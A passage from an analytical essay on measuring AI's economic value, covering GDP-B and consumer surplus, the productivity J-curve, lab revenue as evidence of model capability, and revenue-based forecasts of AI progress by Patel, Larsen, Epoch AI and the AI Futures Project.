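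The method also works when the product is free. People take 100 units and spend nothing on them, so GDP doesn't change. At last year's prices, their purchases would have cost 410,000. The average of the two comparisons gives growth of about 1.25%, or 5,000, which again equals the consumer surplus.

For real products, the researchers have to estimate demand through choice experiments. One estimate came from the Facebook experiment, which paid some people to stay off the site for a month. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), from Sex, Drugs and Economics, describes another experiment, which asked students in the Netherlands for the smallest payment they would accept to give up their smartphone cameras for a month. The researchers selected one in 50 students and drew a random price for each. If a student had asked for less than the drawn price, the researchers paid that price and covered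 the cameras with signed tape that would break if anyone peeled it off. As in the Facebook experiment, students who asked for too much only risked losing a good deal.

In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) found that counting Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that counting improvements in smartphones would add about 0.63. The smartphone figure is large for an economy that normally grows by 2–3% a year, and a small group of Dutch students is weak evidence for it. Marshall's warning about prices far from the usual ones also applies to reservation prices. Brynjolfsson (2025) says the method can also give a lower bound on the growth that a new good adds.

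Another objection, from the blog that describes the camera experiment, is that valuing only a few popular goods distorts growth. For example, smartphone cameras replaced ordinary cameras, and the surplus people got from ordinary cameras has mostly gone. If GDP-B added chatbots but left out a fall in the value of search engines or question-and-answer websites, it would overstate the gain. Measuring every good this way would solve the problem but take far more work than today's price surveys.

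### The case that GDP misses little

The strongest evidence against large measurement errors comes from an earlier debate over whether American productivity growth had really slowed. Labor productivity grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by only about 1.3% a year over the following decade, while smartphones, search engines and social media spread. Some economists suggested that there had been no real slowdown and that the statistics missed the benefits of digital products.

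*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson 2017) tests whether uncounted gains from digital technology explain the slowdown. Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and it did not slow more in those that used or produced more information technology. By 2015, annual US output was at least $2.7 trillion lower than it would have been without the slowdown, more than three times the largest published estimate of the surplus from internet-related technology. To make up even a modest part of the missing output, the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to grow several times as fast as the statistics showed. Measured national income did exceed measured output, as it might if firms were paying workers to make products they then gave away, but the gap opened before the slowdown began and came from unusually high profits, not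 wages.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found that official statistics overstated the prices of computers and other hardware. But mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it gets worse over time, and its effect on productivity had shrunk. America made more of its own hardware before 2004, so correcting the prices raises productivity growth more in the earlier period than in the later one, which makes the slowdown slightly larger.

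They also argued that most of the benefit of free digital services lies outside what GDP is meant to measure. GDP covers market production and leaves out most of what people do for themselves, such as cooking dinner or looking after their own children. A traveler who plans a holiday with a free chatbot in ten minutes instead of two hours gains free time, but no firm produces anything more. If the traveler would otherwise have paid a travel agent, GDP falls. On this view GDP is working as intended, and measuring how much better off people are requires another statistic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would agree that GDP measures production, which is why they proposed GDP-B.

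AI's unmeasured benefits to consumers are also small so far compared with the whole economy. Based on the surveys of AI users, American consumer surplus rose by an estimated $67 billion in the year to July 2026. Counting all of it in a $30 trillion economy would have raised that year's growth by about 0.2 percentage points, and the true rise in surplus may have been smaller. The gains are large compared with what consumers pay for AI, but too small to turn a weak year for the economy into a strong one.

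GDP also leaves out some of AI's costs. An article from Brookings, a research organization, lists cybersecurity risks, lost privacy and the erosion of intellectual property among them. Adding only the missing benefits to GDP would bias the result upwards.

Syverson's evidence is about earlier technology, and his argument about implausibly fast growth is weaker for AI. The AI industry's real output may well be growing many times as fast as its sales, as Korinek and McKelvey's estimates suggest. But most of that output goes to other firms, so its benefits should reach GDP through what those firms produce. For example, if AI lets insurers cut their premiums, real GDP will rise as long as the price index for insurance reflects the cut.

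### The productivity J-curve

Businesses may also need years to turn a useful technology into higher output. As Fruits and Stout explain, firms that adopt a technology such as electricity or computers first have to redesign their processes, train staff and develop new ways of doing business. This takes time and money but produces nothing to sell, so measured productivity stalls or falls before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

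Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year, $10 million in total. For two years, ten of them stop their normal work to rebuild the firm's procedures around AI. Sales fall to $9 million a year, and measured output per employee falls by 10%, to $90,000. In the third year everyone returns to normal work, and the new procedures raise sales to $12 million. Measured output per employee rises by a third, to $120,000.

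If statisticians counted the ten employees' work as an investment worth $1 million a year, output would have stayed at $10 million for the first two years and then risen by 20%. Leaving it out makes the early years look too weak and the recovery too strong. GDP eventually includes these gains, but not the surplus from a free chatbot. The J-curve concerns investment that firms don't record, so Syverson could help develop it while doubting that GDP was missing large consumer benefits.

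The J-curve theory makes it hard to draw conclusions from weak productivity figures. Fruits and Stout point out that flat figures could mean either that AI's gains are small or that firms are still adjusting, and that existing research can't yet show which is true. The theory could excuse any disappointing result unless it also makes predictions that could fail. If it is right, firms should now be spending heavily on retraining and reorganization, and productivity growth should speed up first in the industries that started earliest.

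Productivity has risen faster recently, but AI doesn't seem to be the main cause. Axios reports that output per hour grew by 2.5% over the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 1.6% a year over the past two decades. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found that total factor productivity, which also accounts for the capital that workers use, had barely changed. Firms were getting more out of existing factories, servers and hotel rooms. Productivity did grow faster in industries that use a lot of AI, but this was already true before the pandemic. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far.

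These results fit the early part of a J-curve, but they also fit an AI boom that has mostly raised investment. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether the productivity gap between the industries most exposed to AI, such as information and finance, and other industries widens. As of July 2026, the gap had been fairly steady. Bontadini and colleagues' estimates suggest that firms have not yet invested enough in reorganizing their work to get the full benefit of cheaper AI, as expected early in a J-curve.

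## What revenue and surplus can show about capability

The links between a model's quality and a lab's income fit into one equation:

revenue = captured share × users × use per user × value per use

The product of the last three terms is total value, and the captured share is the fraction of that value that reaches the lab. Better models raise the value of each use.

Suppose a lab has a million users who each complete 100 tasks a year, and each task is worth $1 to them. The total value is $100 million, and the lab captures 30% of it, or $30 million, as revenue. A year later, a better model makes each task worth $2, and the lab has 50% more users. But rivals have caught up, and the lab now captures only 10% of the value. The total value has tripled to $300 million, while the lab's revenue is still $30 million.

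An outsider needs all the other terms to work back from revenue to value per use. Anthropic's revenue and its number of large customers both grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so revenue per large customer, which is the product of the other three terms, hardly changed. That is equally consistent with models that were no more valuable per task than a year earlier and with tasks worth twice as much, with Anthropic capturing half as large a share of that value.

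AI companies partly choose what share of their models' value they capture as revenue. In *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, Albergotti (April 2026) found that a $20 Anthropic subscription ran out much sooner on a coding project than OpenAI's did, and that Anthropic charged more for extra use. He thought OpenAI might be giving up revenue now to have more customers later. Anthropic's higher revenue at the time was therefore weak evidence that its models were better. He wanted the labs to publish how many tokens they produce, how many they charge for and the average price, which would supply much of the missing information.

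Some developers capture almost none of the value of their models. According to *Edition 15* of a newsletter on AI (Patience, 2026), by October 2026 Meta had released a model that competed with the leading labs' best and then published the weights of another. It made no money directly from either. Patience adds that open-weight models can hold down everyone's prices without winning much of the market, because customers only need the option of switching.

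A lab's revenue also depends on how it divides its computing between serving customers and research. OpenAI used about a quarter of its computing to serve customers in early 2024 and perhaps half by mid-2026, according to 张's *AI模型越智能、算力越值钱，普通用户将被“价格挤出”*. A shift like that raises revenue without improving any model. In August, Dylan Patel and his host on the Dwarkesh Podcast discussed labs moving computing from customers to research as models become more useful for developing their successors. A lab that did this could earn less while its models were improving fastest.

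### Dwarkesh Patel's argument from low revenue

In December 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that low revenue showed that AI models were still much less capable than people. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He reasoned that if models could do the same work, customers would spend trillions a year on tokens. He called the labs' revenue "4 orders of magnitude off", or about 10,000 times too small.

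Patel rejects the usual reply that new technology takes time to spread, calling it "cope", meaning an excuse. He argues that a human-level AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. A firm that had tested one copy would also know what the others were like, and firms already hire people all the time despite the risk and trouble. He also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects a human-level AI to find useful work immediately, as skilled immigrants do in a new country.

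These comparisons address how quickly firms would adopt such a model, not what they would pay for it. An engineer can earn $250,000 a year because nobody can copy that engineer. If two labs could each supply an equally good AI engineer for the cost of running a chip, competition would keep both from charging close to that much. A comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site made this objection to a later essay by Patel. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, could run a human-level engineer, its output might be worth $250,000 a year, but its rent would depend on supply and demand. At an assumed $3 an hour, a year's rent is about $26,000, so a lab selling at cost would receive about a tenth of the value.

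Dwarkesh Patel himself accepts the premise of this objection. In the same December essay, he expects competition to stay fierce, with the top three labs trading places every month or so. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, his February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he says that a lab's margin "is limited by how good the alternative is". If so, revenue depends on the gap between labs, and a human-level model with close rivals could earn far less than the wages it replaced.

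### How much of the gap competition explains

Four orders of magnitude is too many. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run-rate of about $30 billion at the start of 2026. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, a round number within Patel's range, the gap is a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. It divides into three parts:

revenue ÷ wages = captured share × share of suitable work that AI already does × share of knowledge work that models could do

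Every row of the next table gives the same revenue, 0.1% of wages.

| Captured share | Suitable work AI already does | Knowledge work models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3% | 10% | 33% |
| 3% | 3.3% | 100% |

A captured share of 3% explains a factor of about 33, which is one and a half of the three orders of magnitude. Slow adoption and the models' own limits have to explain the remaining factor of 30, or 300 if the gap is four orders. Human-level models, in the bottom row, fit the revenue only if firms had given AI about one thirtieth of the work it could do for them. Patel's case against slow diffusion is strongest here, because firms would have been turning down AI workers that cost 3% of the usual wage.

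The true captured share is probably higher than 3%. American workers' reported time savings were worth about $280 billion a year in mid-2026, and the two labs' business revenue was about $48 billion. That implies a captured share of 17%, or more if workers overestimate how much time they save. At that share, competition explains less than a factor of ten. If a tenth of suitable work was handed to them, models could have done about 6% of knowledge work. The conclusion that models could not yet replace most knowledge workers still holds, but by a much smaller margin than a factor of 10,000 suggests.

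Chip rents give separate support. Dwarkesh Podcast's July 2026 essay *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that smarter models earn more from the same computing, so buyers will bid up its price. If human-level models had existed at the end of 2025, anyone could have rented a chip for $26,000 a year and got $250,000 of work out of it. There were far too few chips for all the firms that would have wanted to do this, so rents would have climbed until only the most valuable work was worth running. In fact, by 张's account, rents for computing on short notice were at a low in February 2026.

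A price war between labs could not have hidden that demand, because the labs would still have had to rent the chips. Only very slow adoption could have hidden it. Chip rents had risen more than 40% by July.

### Amodei's reply on diffusion

In the February interview, Amodei agrees that human-level AI did not exist yet. If there were "a country of geniuses in a data center", he says, "we would know it". He disagrees about how quickly the money would follow. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Any developer can easily start using it, but individual enthusiasts and small start-ups adopt new features many months before a large food company does. The large company must complete legal and security reviews, and its leaders must justify the cost and plan a rollout to thousands of developers.

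Both kinds of customer use the same model, so the delay at large companies is good evidence that diffusion takes time even for a tool that works. Part of the delay may still come from the model if large companies have older and messier software, on which the same agent does less well. Months of delay can't account for a factor of 30 unless they affect nearly everything.

Amodei guesses that trillions in revenue might arrive one or two years after human-level AI, and allows for up to five, though he doubts it would take that long. If he is right, low revenue in a given year is poor evidence about what the newest models can do. It is better evidence about models from a few years earlier, which firms have had time to adopt.

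### What revenue has done since

The labs' combined annualized revenue quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026, to $121 billion. Knowledge workers' pay went from 1,000 times that revenue to about 250 times. In December 2025, Patel expected labs to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress in getting models to learn on the job. By the end of September 2026, they were more than halfway to $200 billion.

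Some of the growth was too sudden to reflect capability alone. According to Benedict Evans' *31 June 2026* (2026), a technology newsletter, Anthropic's revenue run-rate rose from $30 billion in April to $47 billion in May. Much of that increase probably came from new customers, more computing capacity or heavier use of existing agents, although models do improve in steps.

Wider margins also contributed to Anthropic's revenue growth. According to 张, Patel's July essay put Anthropic's margin on serving customers at 40% in mid-2025 and above 80% a year later. At a 40% margin, a dollar of computing brings in $1.67. At 80%, it brings in $5, three times as much. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while the industry's computing grew threefold, and the wider margin alone accounts for most of the difference. Some of the increase in margin may reflect scarce computing instead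 of better models.

Profit is a worse guide to capability than revenue. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, up from $12.1 billion a year earlier, and attributes it largely to computing. But the company's operating loss, which includes its computing bill, was only $0.6 billion, so nearly all of the net loss must have come from items outside its normal business. Taking the larger net loss as a sign of weaker models would therefore have been a mistake.

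Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast for superintelligence in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have put it most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His main reasons are AI's results in mathematics, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Revenue is not among them. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the lab's overall progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

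Patel has kept much of his view of current models. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that AIs were still worse than people at almost everything, and that their weak ability to learn made them less productive. He wrote that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He expects AI research to advance first, because its results are easy to check, and to lead to the other abilities.

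If he is right about the order, revenue might not reflect the change that matters most, since AI research employs few people. The labs also use their own models without paying for them as customers do. Patel writes that by the end of August, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most were each using over $7,000 of internal coding agents a day, up from around $1,000 at the start of the summer. At $7,000 a day, each would use $1.75 million over 250 working days, and OpenAI records no revenue from it. OpenAI must think this work is valuable to give its own staff so much scarce computing instead of selling it to customers, though it could be wrong.

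### Why low and high revenue are not equally informative

An invented example shows how much a revenue figure should change someone's mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a large part of skilled office work, then learns whether the model's revenue two years after release is high or low. The table gives the assumed chances of each result.

| Market | If the model is able | If it is not | Chance it is able, after low revenue | Chance it is able, after high revenue |
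|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 95% chance of high revenue | 10% chance of high revenue | 5% | 90% |
| Several similar labs | 40% chance of high revenue | 5% chance of high revenue | 39% | 89% |

When only one lab sells a model, low revenue is strong evidence against capability. An able model would earn little 5% of the time and a weak one 90% of the time, so low revenue lowers the forecaster's estimate that the model is able from 50% to 5 / (5 + 90), or about 5%. When several similar labs compete, even an able model often earns little because competition holds prices down, so low revenue lowers the estimate only to 39%. High revenue raises the estimate from 50% to about 90% in both markets, because customers seldom spend a lot for two years on a model that can't do the work.

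How strongly high revenue indicates capability depends on how often weak models earn a lot. Subsidies, staff targets for AI use and fear of falling behind rivals can all raise revenue for a while. If the revenue figure covered only one quarter in a market with several labs, and a weak model had a 20% chance of high revenue that quarter instead of 5%, high revenue would raise the estimate only to 67%. Revenue is better evidence when it has lasted through several budget rounds and comes from customers who are free to leave.

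Low revenue in the first months after release is weak evidence about capability, whether the market has one seller or several, because even a very good model needs time to spread. When computing is scarce, prices rise with the value of the work, so a market with several labs behaves more like one with a single seller. In late 2026, revenue from frontier models was more informative about capability than revenue from budget models, because frontier prices still depended on a lab's lead.

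A revenue run-rate of $121 billion is good evidence that the models are useful for some kinds of work, mainly programming. It is also weaker evidence that they can't do most of what knowledge workers do, since models that could would probably have earned more by now.

### Consumer surplus as a sign of capability

Surplus includes the value that free users get, so a price war doesn't make it fall. But it also depends on things that have little to do with the model, such as the next-best alternative. Suppose a chatbot saves someone $30 of trouble a month and a free search engine would save them $10. Without the chatbot, they would lose $20 a month. If the search engine improves until it saves $25, they would lose only $5, although the chatbot is as good as before and the user is no worse off.

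A price cut or a stronger habit can also raise surplus while the model stays the same.

Recent American figures show how far surplus and capability can diverge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026. Anthropic estimates that, over roughly the same period, the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. That estimate covers only one company's technical work, but the rise would be hard to explain if models had stopped improving.

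If the fall wasn't chance, new users could account for all of it. In March about 115 million users valued AI at an average of $124.50 a month. If 10 million people then started using it and valued it at half as much, the average would drop to about $119.50, even though no existing user valued AI any less. Another possibility is that the newest abilities, such as running long programming jobs, matter little to people who want help with recipes and emails. Many of these people use free versions, which may not include a lab's strongest model.

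Surplus is therefore weak evidence about the pace of progress. It is better evidence that current models are useful to ordinary people, because people who say they would turn down money to keep a free tool probably get something out of it. The surveys could measure progress more directly by asking people how much they would need to be paid to go back to last year's models, rather than to give up AI for a month. The answer would depend much less on search engines or habit, since the user would still have a chatbot.

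### What buyers pay for a better model

When a lab sells a new model beside the old one, businesses' choices between them give evidence of how much they value the improvement. A firm that moves from a $1 model to a $3 model for the same task values the improvement at $2 or more, apart from any cost of switching. A firm that stays with the old model either values the improvement at less than $2 or hasn't tried the new model yet. The share of buyers who switch at a given premium gives one point on the demand curve for the improvement, much as the share of people who refused a given payment to give up Facebook did for Facebook.

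A price premium is most useful as evidence of capability right after launch. The higher prices that followed Anthropic's and OpenAI's top releases in 2026 later faded, and a premium measured months after launch mostly reflects how close the competition is.

A new model's price premium can also come from higher costs. If the model uses three times as much computing per task, tripling the price only keeps the lab's percentage margin the same. Buyers who pay the premium still show that they value the extra quality. When a lab charges the same price for a new model as for the old one, the price doesn't show how much better the new model is, but the speed at which buyers switch is useful evidence. Old contracts and software can also distort price comparisons, as when firms paid more per token for GPT-4o than for the much stronger GPT-5.5.

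### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Another series tracks the price of reaching a given benchmark score. The blog post *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites an estimate from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that this price falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3-level performance cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and 6 cents in 2024.

A fast fall in the price of a given level of performance shows that labs are getting more efficient, chips are getting cheaper or markups are shrinking, but not that the best models are improving. If every lab had spent the past three years only making GPT-4 cheaper, the price of GPT-4's performance could have fallen just as fast.

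The price series is more useful for predicting when an ability will spread. A model that can do an accountant's job for $500 an hour will replace few accountants, but if the price falls tenfold each year, the same work will cost $5 an hour two years later. Competitors often drive prices down. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 ranked second in capability among 105 models that Epoch AI tracked and cost a fraction as much as its rivals, so it brought in far less per token than weaker models had.

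### Tests built from paid work

Benchmarks made from real jobs avoid most of these problems, because a model's score doesn't depend on its price, competing models or its users' habits. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A typical task is a report, spreadsheet or presentation that takes an experienced professional about seven hours. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch matched or beat the expert in just under half of cases, and by December OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

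The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month after GDPval, tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, architectural drawings and games. The projects took people about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's version. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

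The two launch scores come from the same autumn but differ about twentyfold. The projects behind the lower score are longer, and many involve video, audio or 3D design, which models handled worse than text. One mistake can also make a whole project unacceptable, while a slightly flawed report may still beat a human's. Either score alone would give a misleading picture of what AI could do at the end of 2025. The labs' revenue at that time was about a thousandth of knowledge workers' pay, which is closer to what the lower score would suggest, although revenue also depends on price and adoption.

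Labs can train models specifically to score well on tests. Revenue mostly avoids this problem because customers won't keep paying for work that fails. Patel's December essay quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that labs pay experts billions of dollars to write questions and example answers aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. Scores can then rise faster than usefulness on work that nobody trained for. In Patel's summary, models were getting more impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but more useful at the rate skeptics predicted.

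Researchers could compare test results with spending, one occupation at a time. Suppose models match experts on a bookkeeping test. If accounting firms are spending heavily on the models a year later, the test probably measured a real ability. If the firms have tried the models and gone back to doing the work by hand, the test left out some part of the job. If most firms haven't tried them, the delay is due to slow adoption, and low spending by accountants is not evidence about what the models can do.

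## Forecasting AI progress from revenue trends

Some forecasters rely less on the level of AI revenue than on its growth. They extend the trend until revenue reaches an amount that they think only a far more capable AI could earn, and take that date as their forecast. If revenue is R today and multiplies by g each year, it reaches a threshold R* after

years = ln(R* / R) / ln g

The forecaster has to guess the threshold and assume that g will last.

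### Larsen's argument

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, made the simplest version of the argument in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen expected the leading lab's annual revenue to be between $100 billion and $10 trillion when human-level AI arrives. Anything lower would mean human-level AI arriving in 2026, which Larsen thought unlikely. At the top of the range, one company's revenue would equal about a tenth of today's world GDP and the whole industry's perhaps half or more, which Larsen doubted was possible without human-level AI. If tenfold growth continued, Anthropic would pass $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so human-level AI would arrive between those dates.

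Larsen was more confident in the range than in the trend and expected growth to slow. The table starts from Anthropic's run-rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026 and shows when the run-rate would reach each amount.

| Revenue | Tenfold growth a year | Sixfold | Threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | December 2026 | December 2026 | January 2027 |
| $1 trillion | December 2027 | March 2028 | February 2029 |
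| $10 trillion | December 2028 | July 2029 | March 2031 |

When growth is tenfold, a hundredfold uncertainty about the threshold covers only two years. At threefold growth it covers more than four.

The right value of g is hard to estimate. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Sustained for a year, those rates would multiply revenue by about 35 and by less than five, respectively. In mid-October, Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, inferred monthly revenue from the quarterly figures and concluded that the company had barely grown from July to September. Anthropic's run-rate then rose by $10 billion in October. As Ehsan points out, Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

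Part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. In 2025 its revenue run-rate grew ninefold, while the two labs' combined run-rate grew about 4.6-fold. A lab can't keep gaining market share forever, so the combined rate is the better guide to long-run growth.

Computing also limits the trend. If Anthropic triples its spending on computing for customers while its revenue grows tenfold, each dollar of computing has to bring in more than three times as much. Anthropic has managed a similar rise once, when its margins widened and its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $1.67 to $5. Tripling that figure again would mean $15 and a margin of 93%, and a third tripling would mean $45 and a margin of 98%. Rivals with similar models would have a strong incentive to undercut those prices. Anthropic could also move computing from research to customers, but if 40% of its computing already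 serves customers, that would raise revenue at most 2.5-fold, and only once.

The lower threshold of $100 billion looks too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic together passed it in August 2026 with models that still could not do most knowledge work. Critics also point out that Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion without anything like human-level AI. That comparison is a little unfair, because most of a retailer's revenue goes to its suppliers, and retailers usually grow by taking a larger share of existing spending.

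### Whether the argument is circular

One critic answered Larsen with a parody about a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks. At that rate it will soon be bigger than any dog in history, and only a mutant could grow that big, so the puppy must be a mutant.

If revenue can reach $10 trillion only with human-level AI, anyone who predicts that revenue has already predicted human-level AI, and can't count the predicted revenue as separate evidence for it. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 can't consistently give a 50% chance to $10 trillion of revenue by then, and will expect the revenue trend to break.

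Larsen's defenders replied that puppies are a poor comparison, because people have seen many puppies stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do all the work that people do and so has no obvious adult size. Another reply was that the argument is about speed and can be made without the term "human-level AI". It is not circular to say that Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years if its revenue keeps growing at this rate.

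Recorded revenue is evidence about AI progress, though critics are right that projected revenue is not. A skeptic who expected AI revenue to stall at $10 billion should have changed their mind when Anthropic alone passed $80 billion, and their current view of the models should explain why customers pay that much.

The debate also produced a better version of the argument. One participant could imagine models only slightly better than today's earning $10 trillion after spreading through the economy for a decade, and a defender of the argument agreed. But there wouldn't be time for that by 2029, since firms would first have to build products around the models and reorganize whole industries. Revenue of $10 trillion would therefore be strong evidence of AI that can do people's jobs without those changes if it came by 2029, but much weaker evidence if it came in 2036.

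Schubert (2026) argues more cautiously in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that rising revenue is perhaps the most direct evidence that AI will make up much of the economy in ten years, and that the burden of proof is on people who expect its growth to slow dramatically. Yarrow Bouchard objected in the comments that a trend proves nothing without an account of its cause, since by simple extrapolation an accelerating car would eventually exceed the speed of light.

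The objection is fair against anyone who uses only the chart. Schubert's case is stronger because there is a known cause, which is that models have become able to do more paid work, and some reason to expect that to continue. But a forecast based on that cause depends on how fast the models will improve, which we can't determine from the revenue chart.

### Epoch AI's six years

You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at about a thousandth of the world economy in August 2026 and note that threefold annual growth is roughly tenfold every two years. At that rate, AI revenue would match the world economy in about six years. They call the calculation very naive and say it isn't a reasonable forecast, but they use it to argue that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. They don't try to predict when AI will reach human level.

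The circularity objection doesn't apply because this leaves both outcomes open. Readers can also check it each year. You and Bye add a nearer-term test. They say that if the two labs' combined revenue exceeds $300 billion a year by August 2027, and benchmark scores keep rising quickly until then, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving at that point. Reaching $300 billion from September's $121 billion would require growth of about 2.7-fold a year.

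Most fast-growing companies slow down well before this. In the comments on Schubert's essay, Josh You quoted an analysis of software companies whose growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If OpenAI and Anthropic started from $121 billion in combined annual revenue, tripling each year, and then followed that pattern, they would reach between $1.8 trillion and $3.7 trillion after six years. Constant tripling would take them to $88 trillion. So far they haven't slowed down. Their combined growth was faster in 2025 than in 2024 and faster again in early 2026. Josh You did not think this proved that transformative AI was imminent, but he did think it ruled out AI being just another advance on the scale of smartphones or the internet. He credited those with about $1 trillion a year for the leading companies, which is less than even the slower projections for AI.

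AI could reshape the economy even if revenue growth slowed. If several labs sold equally good models close to cost, AI could do a large share of the world's work while the labs' revenue stayed small. Both of You and Bye's outcomes would then happen at once, but someone who watched only revenue would notice only the slowdown.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published an earlier version of this extrapolation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It started from about $20 billion of revenue growing 4.1-fold a year, which would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That trend implied about $58 billion by the end of September 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic were together at $121 billion. Part of the gap arose because the starting figure was about $10 billion too low. Restarting from $121 billion with the same growth rate brings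 the date forward by only six months, to mid-2031.

The group gave some weight to forecasting from revenue trends but preferred to extrapolate capability directly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually leveled off and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

### The AI Futures Project's revenue method

By August 2026 the group had found a way to combine the two. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading lab would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For one of their three methods, they fitted the leading lab's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points:

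revenue = current revenue × 10^((ECI − current ECI) / 15)

They put the current ECI at 161, rising by 15 points a year, so this formula gives tenfold revenue growth a year. They expected growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold growth a year. At sixfold growth, a tenfold rise in revenue corresponds to a gain of about 19 ECI points instead of 15.

The last step is to guess the leading lab's revenue when the Automated Coder arrives. Suppose, for example, that the guess is $1 trillion. The lab's run-rate was about $65 billion in August, and at sixfold annual growth it would reach $1 trillion in about a year and a half, in early 2028, when the ECI would be about 184.

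Tying the revenue forecast to capability instead of time has the advantage that the forecast adjusts to the pace of AI progress. If data center construction slows, the ECI and the revenue forecast rise more slowly, and if AI speeds up its own development, both rise faster.

The other two methods use evidence about coding. One extrapolates METR's "time horizons", the length of programming tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The other uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. In the simple form of the uplift method, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of (uplift − 1) every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Growing (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

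Each forecaster set their own weights for the three methods, and uplift got the most weight. Lifland and colleagues thought the uplift from an Automated Coder would be easier to predict than its owner's revenue. They also considered time horizons a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue. But time horizons also have a serious weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one parameter in Lifland and colleagues' earlier model, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

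The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same three people chose the parameters for every method. They admit that they may have favored values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Their overall median forecasts still differed by more than two years, at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

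Revenue and uplift had also been diverging. The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* against events, and a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts reports that lab revenue was at 80% of the scenario's prediction, and later above it, when uplift was only at 17%. If revenue closely followed AI's effect on programmers, the two grades should have been much closer.

Lifland and colleagues note that their revenue fit doesn't account for changes in the share of computing that serves customers or in the margin on serving them. They add that revenue might not be exponential in the ECI even if both stayed constant. They used judgment to allow for these limitations, which is partly why they chose five- to sevenfold growth instead of tenfold.

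### What changed in November

The results of METR's November 2026 study of progress inside Anthropic are a useful test of the fit. METR used AECI, an index that combines many tests, like the ECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) reports that the score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast.

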